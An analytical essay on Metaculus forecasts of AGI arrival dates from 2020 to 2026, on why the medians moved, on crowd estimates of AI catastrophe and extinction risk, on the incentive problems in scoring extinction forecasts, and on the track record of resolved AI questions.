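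One drawback is that the question measures an effect of AI that could arrive years late, because power stations and factories take time to build. AI could be doing most intellectual work long before energy use jumped by 30%. The question could also miss the disaster it was partly meant to cover, if AI could overpower humanity without first building a huge industrial base.

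## The fall in forecast AGI dates in 2022–2023 and the movements since

In spring 2022, the median date on the general AI question was in the middle of 2057. About a year later, it had fallen by nearly 26 years to October 2031. Both AGI dates have since moved several times, in both directions. How much to trust the current forecasts depends partly on whether they moved because of news about AI, because forecasters with different views joined, or because people began to read the questions differently.

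### The two series

The weakly general AI question:

| Date of forecast | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | | About 20 |
| August–November 2020 | 2032 | | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | | |
| April 2022 | 2036 | | 354 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | | |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | | |
| Spring or summer 2023 | January 2026 | | 747 |
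| Around New Year 2025 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025, October 2029 | 1,554 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025, May 2030 | 1,663 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026, June 2030 | 1,674 |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | | About 1,700 |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026, November 2029 | About 1,800 |

The general AI question:

| Date of forecast | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters |
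|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | | |
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | | |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2033 | | |
| Spring or summer 2023 | October 2031 | | |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027, April 2043 | 1,437 |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026, April 2038 | 1,499 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028, June 2045 | About 1,800 |
| End of January 2026 | November 2033 | | |
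| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | About 1,800 |
| Mid-2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028, October 2036 | About 1,900 |
| November 2026 or later | 15 April 2030 | | About 1,900 |

The early record is patchy because people mostly recorded the forecast date when it surprised them. Several of the values come from The Decoder's undated news report *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Lifeboat (2023) reposted it on 18 July. The general question's value for 2020 is rough because its source, *Shrinking AGI timelines* by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the median only as 50 years away at the time.

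*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) recorded both medians for 31 October 2022. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gave both in round numbers for March 2023. Most later values come from dated copies of Metaculus's own pages.

The 2032, 2047 and 2036 entries need more care because they come from discussions of "the AGI question" in April 2022, when the date had just dropped by six years to 2036. That drop fits the weakly general question, which had stood at 2042, and not the general one, which stood at 2057.

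The most recent value is the general question's forecast of 15 April 2030. Metaculus displayed it next to a link to a blog post dated 10 November 2026, so it can't be older than that post. It is almost identical to the February 2025 forecast, although the forecast date had moved later by more than three and a half years in between.

### Most of the fall came before ChatGPT

Most of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A month before the release, the weakly general median had already reached 2028 and the general median 2040. By then, the weakly general median had completed more than four-fifths of its fall between spring 2022 and the 2023 report, and the general median about two-thirds.

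The models released in spring 2022 fit the timing better. Within about two months, DeepMind published Chinchilla, a language model that beat much larger ones because it had trained on more text, and Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Google published PaLM, then one of the largest language models, and OpenAI published DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions. Gato was obviously relevant to two questions that require one unified system. The median for the weakly general AI question fell by six years in April, in the middle of these announcements.

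The start of the fall on the general question is harder to explain. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* saw in a plot that the median drifted later throughout 2021 and began to fall that December, before any of these models. The commenter remembered 2021 as a year of strong evidence that larger models kept improving, which makes the drift odd. Another suggested that the fall came from chain-of-thought prompting (having a model write out its reasoning step by step), which started to attract attention at about that time. A third thought the data were too noisy to show which month the fall began.

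The weakly general date also drifted later in 2021, after falling from about 2050 to 2032 during 2020, the year OpenAI published GPT-3. Only about 20 people had forecast at the start of 2020, so a few newcomers could have moved the date a long way. Still, the starting point greatly affects the size of the later fall, which was about 21 years from October 2021 to the 2023 report but only about six from November 2020.

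ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably account for much of the remaining fall. The general median went from 2040 to about 2033 between 31 October 2022 and 24 March 2023, which spans both releases. GPT-4 was only ten days old when Leong posted, so ChatGPT may have had more influence, but two values five months apart aren't enough to separate their effects. One LessWrong commenter explained why a product might change people's views more than a research paper. Before the public could try these systems, the commenter wrote, news about AGI had "the same breathless tone" as cryptocurrency scams, and people had to use GPT-4 themselves to tell it from earlier products that hadn't worked.

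### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The general median hardly changed between the 2023 report and December 2024. Over the next two months or so, it moved 21 months earlier, to April 2030. The likely cause is OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024.

By the end of October 2025 the median was June 2033, and by late January 2026 it was November 2033. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes this as a delay of about two and a half years from the July 2031 median at the start of 2025. The delay from the low point in February was three years and seven months.

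Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, offers several reasons for the reversal:

- AI companies had trained the reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and people had hoped that the gains would carry over to messier work. The models didn't suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event.
- More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models longer to think. Companies had started from almost no thinking time, and there weren't enough chips to repeat the increase.
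- Models kept getting more impressive in demonstrations without changing most workplaces much.
- Unlike a new employee, a model didn't get better at a job over its first few months.

Measured progress did not slow down in 2025, though these are sensible reasons to expect AGI later. Wiblin's follow-up, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, cites an Epoch AI index that combines 40 benchmarks and shows AI advancing two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. In the survey of 2025 forecasts described earlier, Epoch AI found that results on benchmarks related to AI research mostly matched the median forecast. Wiblin has also partly withdrawn the point about thinking time. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that as tasks got longer, the cost of using AI to complete them stayed at about 3% of the cost of hiring a person.

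Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that AI experts, superforecasters and the general public had all expected slower progress. Those 18 months include most of the period in which the Metaculus date was moving later.

The return to earlier dates in 2026 has a clearer trigger. In December 2025, tens of thousands of programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out substantial software projects on its own. The Metaculus crowd seems to have reacted slowly, since the general median was still November 2033 at the end of January. It had moved to September 2032 by mid-March, according to a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki, and to November 2030 by mid-2026.

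In July Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence, including the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue and Anthropic's report that AI was speeding up its research. He concluded that it had brought his own forecast forward by about one year, and he thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. The Metaculus median had moved much more, by three years, in roughly the same period.

Metaculus keeps little record of why its forecasters changed their minds. Its pages list "key factors" that users submit and vote on. At the end of October 2025, the top two on the weakly general question's page were a Chinese war against Taiwan, with 27 votes, and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, with 22. Neither would explain a change of several years in the other question's date.

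### New forecasters

A median can move because people change their minds or because different people start forecasting, as in the example of the two camps. In April 2022 some onlookers already suspected that new forecasters were moving the median. The number of people forecasting on the weakly general question rose from 284 to 354 in a month, and about 60 of the newcomers joined within a few days. Some may have read the new papers carefully, while others may have reacted to alarmed posts on LessWrong.

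The newcomers alone could easily have moved the date by six years. If Metaculus was already using its present recency weights, and the 70 newcomers had the 70 newest forecasts, they would have had about 87% of the weight. Their real share was lower, since some of the earlier forecasters must have updated too.

New forecasters could also have driven the later changes. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the general question gained 62 forecasters, who could have had up to 56% of the weight. By the end of October 2025 it had gained about 300 more, who could have had almost all of it. The forecast date moved more than three years later while those 300 were joining. If they caused that change, they expected AGI later than the existing forecasters did, whereas critics usually suspect that excitement about AI brings in people who expect AGI soon.

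Replacing one kind of forecaster with another could change the forecast date greatly. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for a system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar dates their forecasts to 31 October, when the Metaculus crowd's date for general AI was 2040. The institute's test was if anything easier, since it didn't involve a robot. The two groups had access to the same news, but their dates were about twenty years apart, more than the Metaculus median for general AI had fallen in the preceding six months.

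Following the same people over time removes the effect of newcomers. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* does this for well-known forecasters who had given dates for AGI at least twice. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier, with a few exceptions such as Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI and Mechanize. During 2025, several moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

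The pattern matches Metaculus's, so newcomers probably don't fully explain the changes since 2023. But the chart's author had to decide whose definitions of AGI were similar enough, and rounded the forecasts to four dates. The people in the chart also read one another's work and the Metaculus forecast, so their views may not have changed independently. The chart also doesn't show the change within 2022, when forecasts fell most steeply.

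Metaculus could check whether newcomers caused most of the fall from 2057 to 2040 by recalculating the old medians using only people who had already forecast before each change. If the date still fell as far among them, newcomers weren't the main cause. No such analysis seems to have been published.

### A different reading of the criteria

Forecasters may also have started to take the tests in the question more literally. In 2020 no system was close to passing them, so a forecaster could reasonably skip the details and predict when AGI as they imagined it would arrive. By 2023 language models had passed or nearly passed some of the tests, and a careful forecaster could estimate when they would pass the rest. The forecaster's date could then move much earlier even if their view of AGI in the ordinary sense had not changed.

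The comments on Leong's post contain signs of both readings. One person asked why anyone was still forecasting weakly general AI when Microsoft researchers had already seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Another replied that the question was about its specific criteria and listed them, including the one about the 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A more literal reading could also make the date later, since better language models don't by themselves satisfy the conditions about Atari and SAT training data. The weakly general median has moved later since 2023, from January 2026 to September 2027, during a period of rapid progress. Between October 2025 and mid-2026 it moved earlier by only six weeks, while the general median moved earlier by more than two and a half years.

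The second comparison exaggerates the difference, because a date two years away has less room to move than one nearly eight years away. The time remaining fell by roughly two-fifths for both kinds of AI. Some of the reduction for weakly general AI came from about eight months passing while the forecast date stayed nearly the same.

Forecasts on a related question are better evidence that people answer the questions in different ways. At the end of October 2025, Metaculus's median time from weakly general AI to superintelligence was 32.8 months. Adding this to the median date for weakly general AI gives July 2030 for superintelligence. But the median for general AI was June 2033, so the combined forecasts put superintelligence almost three years before a system that meets the general AI criteria. By mid-2026 the discrepancy had narrowed to about ten months.

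Medians don't add up exactly, and only 332 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,800 on general AI. Some of them may also think that a superintelligent system could exist before any system has used a robot to assemble a model Ferrari, as the general AI question requires. Even so, three years is a large discrepancy if the crowd was forecasting one consistent future. A reader who builds a timeline from several Metaculus questions may be combining the views of different people who interpreted the questions differently.

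No single explanation can account for the 26-year fall. New evidence, new forecasters and a more literal reading of the question would all have brought the dates forward in 2022. They probably reinforced one another, since impressive models attracted people and drew attention to the tests. For the 2026 change, new evidence is the best-supported explanation, because individual forecasters moved in the same direction and the date moved after a specific advance. The 2025 change is the hardest to explain by evidence about AI, but part of it has a simpler cause.

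### Should a good forecast drift?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the founder of LessWrong, has mocked forecasters for updating slowly in predictable directions. He wondered whether Metaculus would do better to forecast what its own forecast would be in three years. If forecasters could see that the date would keep getting earlier, they should have moved it earlier at once.

The principle behind this complaint is called conservation of expected evidence. It requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

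p(now) = E[p(later)]

A rational forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2030 can rise or fall as news arrives, but it has no expected trend. A forecaster who gives it a 30% chance now but expects, on average, to give it 40% next year already has reason to give it 40%.

A forecast can still move in one direction more often than the other. Someone whose forecast is 60% might think there is a two-thirds chance that the next piece of news will raise it to 63%, and a one-third chance that it will lower it to 54%. The average is 60%, as it should be, but most of the changes are upward. Forecasts with a deadline often drift downward. A comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives the example of prediction markets on whether someone would assassinate Vladimir Putin by a given date, where the probability fell constantly as the deadline approached.

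*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives a simple example. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and forecasters give the probability that a zero will come up. The probability starts at 65%. If there is no zero, it falls to 61% after the first roll, to 41% after the fifth and to 10% after the ninth. Anyone could predict the decline on a typical day, but the forecasts are perfect because each day's small fall balances a 10% chance of a jump to 100%.

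The rule applies to probabilities and averages, but not to medians. If the rolling continues until a zero appears, there is at least an even chance that it will appear by the seventh roll. After each failure, the median is again seven rolls away, so it moves a day later. A median date therefore tends to move later as long as the event doesn't happen, even when nobody has made a mistake.

The mid-2026 forecast for general AI shows how large this effect can be. The crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by 26 March 2028 and a 50% chance by 8 November 2030. If March 2028 passes without general AI and forecasters learn nothing else, they should remove the first 25% and scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. The chance of arrival by November 2030 then falls to 25/75, or 33%. The new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of arrival, which is in 2033. The median would have moved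 about three years later in less than two years, without any bad news about AI.

The same calculation explains part of the change in 2025. According to Metaculus, the crowd in February 2025 gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026. If that probability was spread evenly over the period, about 15 percentage points of it fell before the end of January 2026. Removing them moves the median from April 2030 to about August 2032. The true effect would have been smaller, because cumulative probability curves are usually steeper just after the median than years later. But perhaps half of the delay that people attributed to disappointment with AI was what a rational crowd should have reported because another year had passed without general AI.

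Metaculus doesn't remove past dates from old forecasts, so those dates keep their probability until forecasters update. In July 2025 the forecast for the first weakly general AI system still included a 0.1% chance that it had arrived before March 2020.

The probability of AGI by a fixed year avoids the problem with medians. Drawing straight lines between the quartiles gives these rough figures for general AI by the end of 2030:

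| Date of forecast | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 44% |
| February 2025 | 52% |
| End of October 2025 | 37% |
| Mid-2026 | 51% |

These four values go up and down without an obvious trend, as a rational forecast might, although four points can't prove much. A journalist could report the change between December 2024 and mid-2026 as AGI coming more than a year closer, using the median, or as an increase of six or seven percentage points, using the probability.

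Time passing without AGI pushes forecast dates later, so it can't explain the fall in 2022 and 2023. Forecasters must have sharply raised the probability they gave to early AGI. That doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts were unreasonable, since surprising things happen, but the same principle limits how often large increases should occur. If a crowd gives an event a 10% chance, the chance that its forecast will ever reach 50% should be at most 20%. If that chance were 30%, the average later forecast would be at least 15%, and the crowd should have given the event at least that chance from the start. Even perfect forecasters could see one in five of their 10% forecasts rise to 50%.

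A single large fall in the date is therefore only moderate evidence that forecasters updated too slowly or started from a bad estimate. One person in the debate about predictable updating guessed that the trends on Metaculus were about twice as likely if the crowd was updating too slowly as if it was rational, but admitted that the number was made up. If the dates on several AI questions fall together, that adds little evidence, because the same news affects all of them.

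A better test of sluggishness uses many unrelated questions. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to see whether a rise in the Community Prediction on one day made a rise the next day more likely. Scott Alexander prompted the test after noticing that a forecast about the war in Ukraine fell almost every day. He suspected that old forecasts were slowing changes in the combined forecast.

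On most questions, a rise tended to precede a small fall instead, probably because of noise. One odd forecast can move a small crowd's estimate until others correct it. Questions with the most predictions did show slight momentum. The correlation between one day's change and the next was roughly 0.1, so a rise of one percentage point predicted a further rise of about a tenth of a point the next day. The effect disappeared over two days.

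This result is reassuring for ordinary questions, but it doesn't settle the question about AGI, because the test was for momentum from day to day, while critics of the AGI forecast complain about momentum from year to year. A crowd could pass the test and still take three years to absorb what it should have learned in one.

### Extrapolating the fall

A plot in the LessWrong discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* shows how badly a trend in forecasts can mislead. A commenter, using code by Rylan Schaeffer, plotted the median forecast for the general question against the date of the forecast. A straight line through the points fell by 5.5 years for every year that passed. It crossed a second line, on which the predicted date equals the current date, on 9 October 2025, and the commenter gave this as the extrapolated date for AGI.

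The first objection was that the points didn't lie on a line, since they rose through 2021 and then fell steeply. The commenter tried again with only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, which fell by 16 years per year, and got a date of 31 October 2023. Others replied that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance, and that the same points could be read as one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch.

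The first fit was poor. A line that falls by 5.5 years per year and reaches "now" in October 2025 must pass through about 2040 in March 2023, when the real median was about 2033. The second line does pass through 2033, so it matched the forecast at the time much better, and it still implied AGI within eight months.

More fundamentally, the extrapolation conflicts with the rule about expected evidence. Forecasters who in March 2023 expected the trend to continue would have expected to be forecasting immediate AGI by October 2025, so they should already have been forecasting it for around 2025. Their median of 2033 implies that they did not expect this. The plot can support an argument that the crowd was too slow, but that argument also needs evidence about AI or about the crowd's habits, because the slope alone is not enough.

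In October 2025, the crowd was in its most pessimistic period in more than two years. By the end of that month, the median date for general AI was June 2033 rather than "now", about where it had been when the commenter drew the line.

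## Probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from AI

Metaculus has questions about what happens after AGI arrives, as well as when it arrives. The crowd's probability that AI destroys humanity can be about 1% or as high as 50%, depending on the question.

### The questions

In October 2018 Besiroglu began the Ragnarök series, which covers nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change, nanotechnology and AI. Besiroglu's EA Forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. Near-extinction also requires a fall of at least 95% within 25 years. With about 8 billion people alive today, a catastrophe would mean at least 800 million fewer people, and near-extinction would leave at most 400 million.

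The series starts with *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018). Other users have written questions about extinction, such as *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) and *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). The table gives the latest available values.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by 10% or more within five years, by 2100? | 35% | 413 | Late 2025 |
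| If there is a global catastrophe, will AI be the cause? | 25% | 468 | June 2026 |
| If AI causes a catastrophe, will the population fall by 95% or more? | 30% | 329 | June 2026 |
| Will AI cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100? | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Will humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause? | 1% | About 1,800 | October 2025 |
| Will humans be extinct five years after AGI? | 1% | 168 | October 2026 |
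| How long from weakly general AI to superintelligence? | 28.1 months | 357 | October 2026 |

The time from weakly general AI to superintelligence matters for risk because people may find it harder to stay in control if AI improves very quickly. Metaculus forecasters are unsure how long this will take, with a lower quartile of less than nine months and an upper quartile of almost ten years.

Forecasters on other questions about the world five years after AGI expect large economic changes but no collapse in population. In Metaculus's October figures, the median forecasts were a human population of 8.79 billion, world economic growth of 7.4% a year, and 39.7% of Americans having jobs, compared with about 60% today. Only 28 to 41 people had answered each question.

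Some of the risk questions are conditional, so forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. If there is no global catastrophe by 2100, the question of whether AI caused it will never have an answer. Conditional dates are especially easy to misread. In Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), 71 forecasters gave a median of February 2046 for the death of the last human. They could give that date even if they thought such an extinction had only a 1% chance of happening.

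### Multiplying the probabilities

No single Ragnarök question gives the chance that AI will nearly wipe out humanity this century. To get it, a reader has to multiply the chance of a catastrophe, the chance that AI causes it, and the chance that an AI catastrophe reduces the population by 95%:

0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.026, or 2.6%

Without the last factor, the chance of an AI catastrophe of any size is 8.8%. Complete extinction requires one more factor, the chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below 400 million people. Forty-four forecasters put this at 22%, which lowers the product to 0.6%. The same forecasts therefore give answers that differ about fifteenfold, depending on how disaster is defined.

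Metaculus forecasts for extinction and catastrophe can differ widely without contradicting each other, because the questions define different outcomes. The EA Forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* complained that Metaculus gave human extinction a 0.3% chance, while the Ragnarök questions implied 3.66% or 12.16%. But the Ragnarök figures were for a 95% fall in population, which could leave hundreds of millions of people alive. A forecaster who thinks the survivors would probably recover can consistently give extinction a much lower probability.

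The 3.66% and 12.16% figures also differ because the lower one used the Metaculus Prediction, which favoured forecasters with better records, and the higher one used the Community Prediction. If the Metaculus Prediction was a third lower on each of the three questions, the product of the three probabilities would be about 70% lower, almost exactly the difference between the two figures.

Small errors grow in the same way. If Metaculus rounded each of the three current values to the nearest percentage point, the product of the unrounded values is between 2.5% and 2.8%, so this rounding hardly matters. Rounding by the forecasters themselves could matter more, because they favor multiples of five and all three medians are multiples of five. The product would be 1.5% if each median were five points lower and 4.2% if each were five points higher.

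Multiplying medians also assumes that one crowd answered all the questions consistently. Suppose half the forecasters give the three probabilities as 60%, 80% and 80%, and the other half give 10% for each. Multiplying each half's answers gives an overall risk of 38% for the first half and 0.1% for the second, for an average of 19%. Averaging each question first and then multiplying gives only 7%. The real questions have different numbers of forecasters, so at least some people answered one question and skipped another.

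Forecasters also disagree widely. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post apparently from early 2025, reports that the middle half of forecasts on whether AI would cause the catastrophe ran from 15% to 75%. The medians at the time were 33%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 6.6%, two and a half times the current figure.

Another calculation uses the date on which AGI arrives. In *Forecasting thread*, Lifland estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods, multiplied each risk by the chance of arrival in that period, and added the results to get about 50%. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, though people may survive it. The discussion led to Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022), where the crowd put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if it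 arrives in the 2030s, and about 15% if it arrives later. Combined with the mid-2026 forecast for general AI, these figures give an overall risk of roughly a third.

That is far from the 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The two forecasts are consistent only if nearly all existential catastrophes leave some people alive for at least five years. More probably, people with different views answered the two questions.

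### No reward for predicting extinction

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to receive a score. A forecaster who believes that the chance of extinction is q and reports p can therefore collect a score only if humanity survives. Under the log score, their expected score is

(1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0, whatever q is, so the score is no longer proper. Someone who believes the risk is 20% would expect a baseline score of +54 for reporting it honestly and +80 for entering 0.1%, the site's minimum. Someone who believes it is 1% would gain only about one point by entering 0.1%. The people most worried about extinction therefore have the most to gain from understating the risk, and if they did so, the crowd's forecast would be too low.

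A Metaculus user described this strategy in a comment labelled "pseudo humorous", and readers of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* argued about whether anyone followed it. One thought that some forecasters did. Another pointed out that points from a question ending in 2100 matter only if the forecaster is alive and still cares about them, and Metaculus still exists. He put the chance of all three at about one in 10,000, so the 26 points in the example above would be worth almost nothing today. He agreed that the argument was stronger for questions that end sooner, which would include extinction five years after AGI.

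In January 2025, Metaculus's lower quartile for human extinction by 2100 was 0.1%, the lowest value the site accepts, so forecasts with at least a quarter of the total weight were at that minimum. Some of those forecasters may have wanted points, and others may sincerely have thought extinction was very unlikely, but the two groups can't be told apart from their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, a thousandth of Metaculus's minimum.

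Forecasters face little immediate penalty for exaggerating, since anyone who enters 99% to raise the alarm loses no points until the question resolves. In October 2024, when 70 people had forecast whether humans would be extinct five years after AGI, Metaculus showed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. About nine near-certain forecasts would be enough to produce that mean, but they would have little effect on the median.

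### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to ask forecasters what people will believe at a date when the forecasters can still be rewarded. On a Metaculus (2018) question, 145 forecasters gave an 85% chance that the site's own forecasts will still treat AI as a global catastrophic risk by 2040. Yudkowsky created a Manifold market on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, but set it to end without an answer in 2027, so traders can gain only by predicting how the price will move. Its price was 13% when a similar market that would end with an answer was at 5%. The difference may show how much the usual incentive lowers prices, but Yudkowsky's market may also have attracted people who share his pessimism.

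*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, in which teams of top forecasters predict each other's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute used a version of this method for questions beyond 2030. Hadshar reports that the people who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower risks. The best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median probability of 0.24% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The superforecasters as a group scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may simply have known better.

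The experimental support for reciprocal scoring is also less direct than it seems. Participants in the experiment described earlier predicted the forecasts of separately recruited superforecasters. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to having two groups predict each other.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can end at random after any forecast. It pays most participants according to how close they came to the final forecast, because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and should know the most. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* instead relies on experts in 2100 to estimate how likely survival had been.

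Another remedy is to use short-term questions, which reward forecasters for matching the facts instead of other people's opinions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find 75 questions whose answers would greatly change their views on AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried experts spent eight weeks looking for similar questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. Forecasters can be scored on such questions once they resolve, but what each answer implies about extinction is still a matter of judgment.

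### 25% or 2%?

In September 2022 the forecasting team Samotsvety published an estimate of a 25% chance that a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, would take over by 2100. A reader commenting on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* asked why this was ten times the Metaculus estimate of 2–2.5%, and whether one group was better or more biased, or forecasts of such risks were just very unreliable.

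The replies mostly compared the forecasters' skill, but the two numbers also describe different events. The reader's figure came from a page of results in *Ragnarök series* (Besiroglu, 2019). That page covered falls in population, so the figure probably refers to AI reducing the population by at least 95% by 2100, for which Hadshar lists a Metaculus figure of 1.9%. A takeover, by contrast, could leave most people alive. The table includes the 2022 tournament for comparison, and all the table's figures are for 2100.

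| Forecasters | AI takeover | AI kills over 10% | AI kills over 95% | AI leaves under 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 25% | | | |
| Metaculus | | 3.99% | 1.9% | |
| AI experts | | 12% | | 3% |
| Superforecasters | | 2.13% | | 0.38% |

Samotsvety and Metaculus did not forecast the same outcome. The difference in definitions would explain the whole gap if about one AI takeover in thirteen killed over 95% of people. Some forecasters in the tournament argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, or that it would rather control humans than destroy them. But for definitions to explain the 3.99% figure as well, only about one takeover in six could kill more than a tenth of humanity, which seems low for an event that sounds so violent. Samotsvety (2022) also left out futures in which another catastrophe comes before advanced AI. If that had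 a 10% chance, including those futures would lower the 25% only to 22.5%.

The forecasters differed too. Samotsvety's number combined estimates from 11 forecasters, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Five of the forecasters hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the team, and their combined estimate was 14%. Lifland, who wrote the post, gave Metaculus's views on AI little weight, partly because he guessed that under 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had at least read it. They may have become better informed by reading it, or they may have absorbed its errors. But reading it can't easily explain a figure as high as 25%, because Hadshar lists Carlsmith's own estimate as 5% by 2070.

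Lifland's estimate was 35%, but he thought that further reflection could move it anywhere from 10% to 90%. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. If one person's estimate can vary that much, a tenfold difference between two groups is not very surprising.

In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive was a quarter of their median for AI killing a tenth of humanity. For the superforecasters, the ratio was less than a fifth. On identical questions, the experts' medians were six to eight times the superforecasters'. Different questions and different forecasters could therefore each account for much of the gap between Samotsvety and Metaculus, and nobody can separate the two effects until Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasters answer the same question.

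### What the numbers can tell a reader

Rankings of risks within one set of forecasts are more useful than any single probability, because the same definitions apply to every risk. In September 2023, forecasters on the Ragnarök questions put the chance of near-extinction from AI at 3.39%, more than ten times the total for all the other causes. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much lower probabilities, but they also considered AI a more likely cause of extinction than nuclear war. For catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, Metaculus forecasters still ranked AI as the likelier cause, while the superforecasters ranked nuclear war higher.

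Large changes on a stable set of questions can also show that opinion has shifted. The Ragnarök figure for near-extinction from AI more than doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, while forecast dates for AGI were moving earlier. Smaller changes may mean little. The forecast chance of extinction five years after AGI was 1% in October 2024, about 7% a few months later, 2% in October 2025 and 1% again a year later. One commenter thought a single comment of theirs had arguably changed the crowd's extinction estimates by about 10%.

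People disagree about whether governments should use such numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that they should not, but accepts that concrete evidence of the danger might come too late. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* argues that even the lowest estimates are alarming, since nobody would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. That comparison depends on the 2% being roughly right. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would mean about one crash in 260 flights.

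Although the superforecasters assigned a low probability to an AI catastrophe, they gave AI the largest share when the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among threats to humanity.

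## How accurate the AI forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI or extinction against events, but Metaculus had resolved 152 questions about AI by May 2023 and has resolved more since. These questions covered topics such as benchmark scores, supercomputers, the value of technology companies and the number of new research papers. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction was more accurate than always guessing 50%, but much less accurate than it was on other subjects.

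### What the record leaves out

A track record covers only resolved questions, which aren't a fair sample of date questions. Questions about events that happen early resolve first, while those about later events stay open and out of the record. When Dillon examined Metaculus's AI questions in 2021, seven of 41 date questions had resolved, and six of those seven events had happened sooner than the crowd expected. Taken alone, the seven questions suggest that the crowd badly underestimated the speed of AI progress.

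Dillon then checked how many of the 41 events should have happened by that time if the crowd was right. The crowd had given eleven of them a chance of 25% or more, and these forecasts implied that about six to eight of the eleven would have happened, but only four had. Once the open questions are included, the crowd seems to have expected slightly too much progress, though eleven questions are weak evidence.

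Other questions are missing because nobody has resolved them. The person who wrote many of the AI questions told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he hadn't. Dillon had only 64 resolved questions of all kinds to study, so another 40 could have changed his results. Metaculus also annuls questions. For example, it annulled part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a 2026 question with 143 forecasters. That part covered the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

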